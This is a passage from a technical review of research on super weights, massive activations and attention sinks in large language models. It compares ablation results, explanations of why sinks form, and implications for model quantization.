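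The sink can also move to another token. Mistral-7B has its massive activation at the opening marker if the text starts with one, and otherwise at the first full stop. An engineer who removed the marker and saw no harm might conclude that it did nothing, although another token had taken over its role. This replacement happens only if the model processes the text again. Deleting the first tokens from memory doesn't cause it, because the remaining keys and values were computed with the old sink present.

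### The 2026 replication

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag repeated the removal on ten models in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (July 2026). For five of them, they used the coordinates that Yu and colleagues had published. ARC-Easy is a set of school science questions with four possible answers each, so guessing scores about 25%.

| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity before and after | ARC-Easy before and after |
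|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2 | 13.09, then 47,951 | 60.6%, then 27.0% |
| OLMo-7B | 2 | 9.59, then 42,024 | 73.3%, then 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48, then 3,543 | 81.9%, then 34.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 8.08, then too large to measure | 80.3%, then 25.6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 3 | 7.44, then too large to measure | 80.8%, then 25.1% |

OLMo-7B is the odd case because it could hardly predict text but still answered most of the questions. The test counts whichever of the four answers the model assigns the highest probability. If the damage makes all four a thousand times less probable, their order stays the same and so does the score. A team that relied on this benchmark would see the score fall by 13 percentage points and might not realise that the model had become useless for writing.

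In the other five models, the researchers removed the two largest weights from the matrices where super weights usually occur. Perplexity changed by less than 0.2%, and accuracy stayed about the same. The researchers conclude that the damage from removing super weights "does not universally apply to all LLMs".

The experiment doesn't support that conclusion for all five models, because Subramanian and colleagues searched for super weights by size. Yu and colleagues had already found that weights larger than the super weight can be harmless. Subramanian and colleagues accept that high magnitude is not enough to identify a super weight, and that the original method may find weights that theirs misses. A weight's size relative to the neuron's other output weights seems to be a better guide. *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization for Large Language Models* (2026) looks for neurons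 whose largest output weight is at least 1,000 times their median output weight. A weight of 0.5 meets this rule if the median is 0.0004, but a weight of 0.8 doesn't if the median is 0.1. The rule recovered the published super weights of LLaMA2-7B, LLaMA2-13B and Llama-3-8B without running the models.

Gemma-2-9B, one of the five, probably has no super weights. Oh and colleagues searched the Gemma-2 family by activation, and zeroing the weights they found caused almost no loss of performance. Even deleting all the neurons' input weights in the same layer made no noticeable difference. Gemma-2 normalises the output of each attention block and MLP before adding it to the residual stream, which may stop one neuron from having such a large effect.

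Three of the other models belong to the Llama 3.1 and 3.2 families. Llama-3.1-405B collapsed when Oh and colleagues removed weights chosen by activation, so the search by size may well have missed similar weights in these three smaller models. The last model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, is harder to judge. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues found that in the related Qwen2-7B, massive activations arise at more than one layer, and preventing them at one layer only partly reduces their effects. If Qwen2.5-1.5B behaves the same way, removing a single weight might do little even if it was the right one.

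### Why the sink forms at the first token

Two papers from May 2026 explain sinks by the network's structure. Li and colleagues attribute them to averaging, as described above. If they are right, any token that doesn't average over earlier ones should become a sink, wherever it is in the text. They tested this in LLaMA2-7B by preventing one token in the middle of a text from attending to anything before it, and that token became a new sink.

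They also produced a sink without changing what the token attended to. If o is the output of attention at the chosen position and μ is the average output, they replaced o with

o′ = μ + λ(o − μ)

A large λ exaggerates whatever distinguishes this token from the average. As λ rose, the token received more attention. Multiplying the whole vector o by λ, which makes it longer without exaggerating the difference in this way, did not create a sink. Both ways of creating a sink also worked in Llama-3-8B.

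This is strong evidence about why the sink forms at the first token, but weaker evidence about why models have sinks at all. The first token's vector would stand out somewhat in any model of this design, but training also produced a neuron that amplifies the difference enormously. In the Pythia models that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues followed through training, massive activations and sinks emerged together after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and then persisted. Because they appear so early and last so long, they probably reduce the training loss, but the structural account doesn't explain how.

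In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) trace massive activations to one layer's normalisation and MLP. In Qwen3-4B, the first token's vector grows abruptly at layer 7 and then keeps nearly the same direction for every input. They argue that attention sinks result from this fixed direction, and they reject the earlier proposal that sinks are an artefact of softmax. Both views could be correct, because the fixed direction explains how heads come to attend to the first token, while softmax could explain why doing so is useful.

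### A resting place for unneeded attention

The softmax explanation proposed by Xiao and colleagues starts from the rule that a head's attention weights must add up to 1. A head that copies names, for example, has nothing useful to add when the text contains no names, but it still has to distribute all of its attention. If it attends to a token whose value is close to zero, it adds almost nothing. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues note that sink tokens do have values close to zero.

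This account predicts that sinks will not form if heads have another way to contribute nothing. Several designs provide one. In gated attention, the model multiplies each head's output by numbers between 0 and 1 that it computes from the current token, so a gate of 0.01 nearly silences the head wherever its attention goes. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, describe the resulting models as free of attention sinks. In *Attention Is Off by One* (2023), Evan Miller proposed a smaller change to softmax:

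weight of token j = exp(s_j) / (1 + Σ exp(s_k))

With the extra 1, all the weights can be close to zero at once. This is equivalent to adding a permanent token whose score and value are both zero, which acts as a built-in sink.

A third design replaces softmax with a sigmoid, 1/(1 + exp(−s)), so each token's weight depends only on its own score s. If 100 tokens each score −7, their weights add up to only 0.09. Li and colleagues compared this design with ordinary softmax by training small models of 152 million parameters from scratch. The sigmoid greatly reduced the sinks, as the resting-place account predicts, but the model learned more slowly and predicted text less well.

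They also tried a design of their own that keeps softmax but rescales each head's output to a standard size. This also suppressed the sinks and improved the model. Averaged over four training runs, the loss on new text fell from 2.781 to 2.742, which lowers perplexity from 16.1 to 15.5.

Both experiments fit both accounts. The second result is compatible with the resting-place account, even though the weights still had to add up to 1, because rescaling makes a resting place useless. If a head attends to an empty token and produces an output of 0.01, the model enlarges that output to the same size as any other, so the head can no longer keep its output small by attending to a sink. The sigmoid result is compatible with Li and colleagues' account because sigmoid weights don't produce an average, so they also remove the difference in spread that Li and colleagues consider the origin of the sink.

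Gated attention is better evidence that the first token is a resting place for attention. The gate acts after the head has taken its average, so the first token still stands out at that point, but the head has a new way to output little. The test isn't perfectly clean, because the gate could also shrink the first token's output and make that token stand out less.

All these designs show that a model can learn to predict text without relying on sinks, but not that an operator could remove the sink from a model that already has one.

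### A brake on mixing

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do LLMs Attend to the First Token?*, argue that sinks prevent too much mixing of information between tokens. Repeated averaging from layer to layer can make the tokens' vectors so similar that the model loses the differences between them. Suppose two tokens' vectors start 8 units apart and each layer halves the gap. After ten layers, they are 0.008 apart. If the heads spend most of their attention on a sink, so that each layer closes only 5% of the gap, the vectors are still 4.8 apart after ten layers.

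This account is compatible with the previous one, since heads that contribute nothing also mix nothing, but it makes its own predictions. Deep models should need sinks more than shallow ones, because they have more layers of mixing, and removing the sink should make the other tokens more alike.

The available experiments test this only indirectly. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues measured how evenly heads spread their attention. The spread was wide in the early layers and narrowed sharply when massive activations appeared, as one would expect of a brake. But a head that gives 80% of its attention to one token must have a narrow spread, so the measurement mostly confirms that there is a sink. It doesn't show what would happen to the other tokens without it.

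Li and colleagues estimated how many independent directions the token vectors occupied in the small models they trained. The number rose from 344 in the ordinary model to 446 in the design that suppressed sinks. If sinks were needed to keep tokens distinct, suppressing them should have lowered the number, so the result seems to be evidence against that idea. But the estimate includes the first token, whose massive activation lowers the number in the ordinary model even if the other tokens are equally varied in both. A better test would leave out the first token and use a much deeper model.

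### Compression of representations

Researchers had noticed separately that token vectors in the middle layers of a transformer seem to lose variety and lie mostly along one direction. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues proved that a massive activation makes this unavoidable. Let M be the squared length of the first token's vector and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Then the share of the total that lies along the strongest direction is at least

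share ≥ (M + αR) / (M + R)

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other vectors line up with the first. Suppose the first vector has a length of 1,000 and 99 others each have a length of 10. M is 1,000,000 and R is 9,900, so even if α is 0, at least 99% of the total lies along one direction.

If the account is right, preventing the massive activation should prevent the compression, and the ablation in Llama-3-8B confirmed this. Variety was measured by entropy, which is zero when everything lies along one direction. Entropy normally falls to 0.02 bits, but without the MLP's contribution to the first token it stayed at 0.4–0.5 bits. In models where massive activations arise in several stages, removing one stage reduced the compression and removing all of them eliminated it.

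So massive activations cause the compression, but compression may not be their function. In the example, the 99 other vectors could carry as much information as before, and the measure would still show strong compression because of one token. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that compression marks a distinct phase of the model's work, between mixing information in the early layers and refining the answer in the late ones. The theorem and the ablation are equally consistent with this proposal and with compression being a side effect, like the noise a heart makes. Testing the proposal would require compressing the other tokens' vectors, or preventing their compression, while leaving the sink unchanged.

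### What the model depends on and what the sink is for

Several groups have shown, by disrupting massive activations in different ways, that many models depend on them. Training can reduce this dependence. Oh and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B for 579 steps while randomly switching off the weights behind its massive activations, less and less often as training went on. They then zeroed the input weights of the top three neurons. The average score on five benchmarks fell from 76.4% to 72.7%, whereas the score of a model fine-tuned in the ordinary way fell from 76.1% to 40.3%. The protection was much weaker with another fine-tuning method, where the score after zeroing was 47.7% with the random switching-off and 40.4% without it.

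The harm from removing a sink also depends on the task. Shi and colleagues weakened the first token's influence in Qwen3-4B by zeroing part of its vector before each attention layer, starting where the massive activation appears. Zeroing 10% of the dimensions raised the average score on five benchmarks from 64.4% to 64.9%, but zeroing all of them lowered it to 37.9%. A model trained with the whole vector zeroed scored 62.2%, so training with the vector zeroed avoided most of the loss. In a version of the model trained for mathematics, zeroing the whole vector barely changed the score on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, which was 20.3% before and 20.9% after. That result conflicts with their conclusion that removing the sink completely always does harm.

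The super weight may do more than produce a massive activation. Graphcore's *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, a summary of the research by Yu and colleagues, reports that restoring the massive activation after removing the weight recovered only some of the lost performance. The rest of the damage must come through other activations that the weight affects. Apple's *the super weight* reports that removing the weight also makes the model much more likely to produce common words such as "the". None of the accounts of sinks obviously predicts this. Suppressing these words could be a separate function of the weight, or the damaged model may produce them because it can no longer use the context.

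Researchers are therefore still uncertain why training produces these components and whether they have one function or several. The same massive activation could absorb surplus attention, limit the mixing of information between tokens and compress representations in some layers, but training might favour it for only one of these effects.

Engineers who compress models can protect these components without settling that question. *Float8@2bits* (2026) found that 8-bit integer compression worked as well as expected once the layers with super weights were left out. In *Security-Enhanced Seed-Based Weight Quantization*, compression raised LLaMA2-7B's loss by 0.067, and the output weights of a single neuron accounted for 0.020 of that increase. Storing four such columns of weights at 16 bits adds roughly 25 kilobytes to the model, or about 0.00003 bits per weight.
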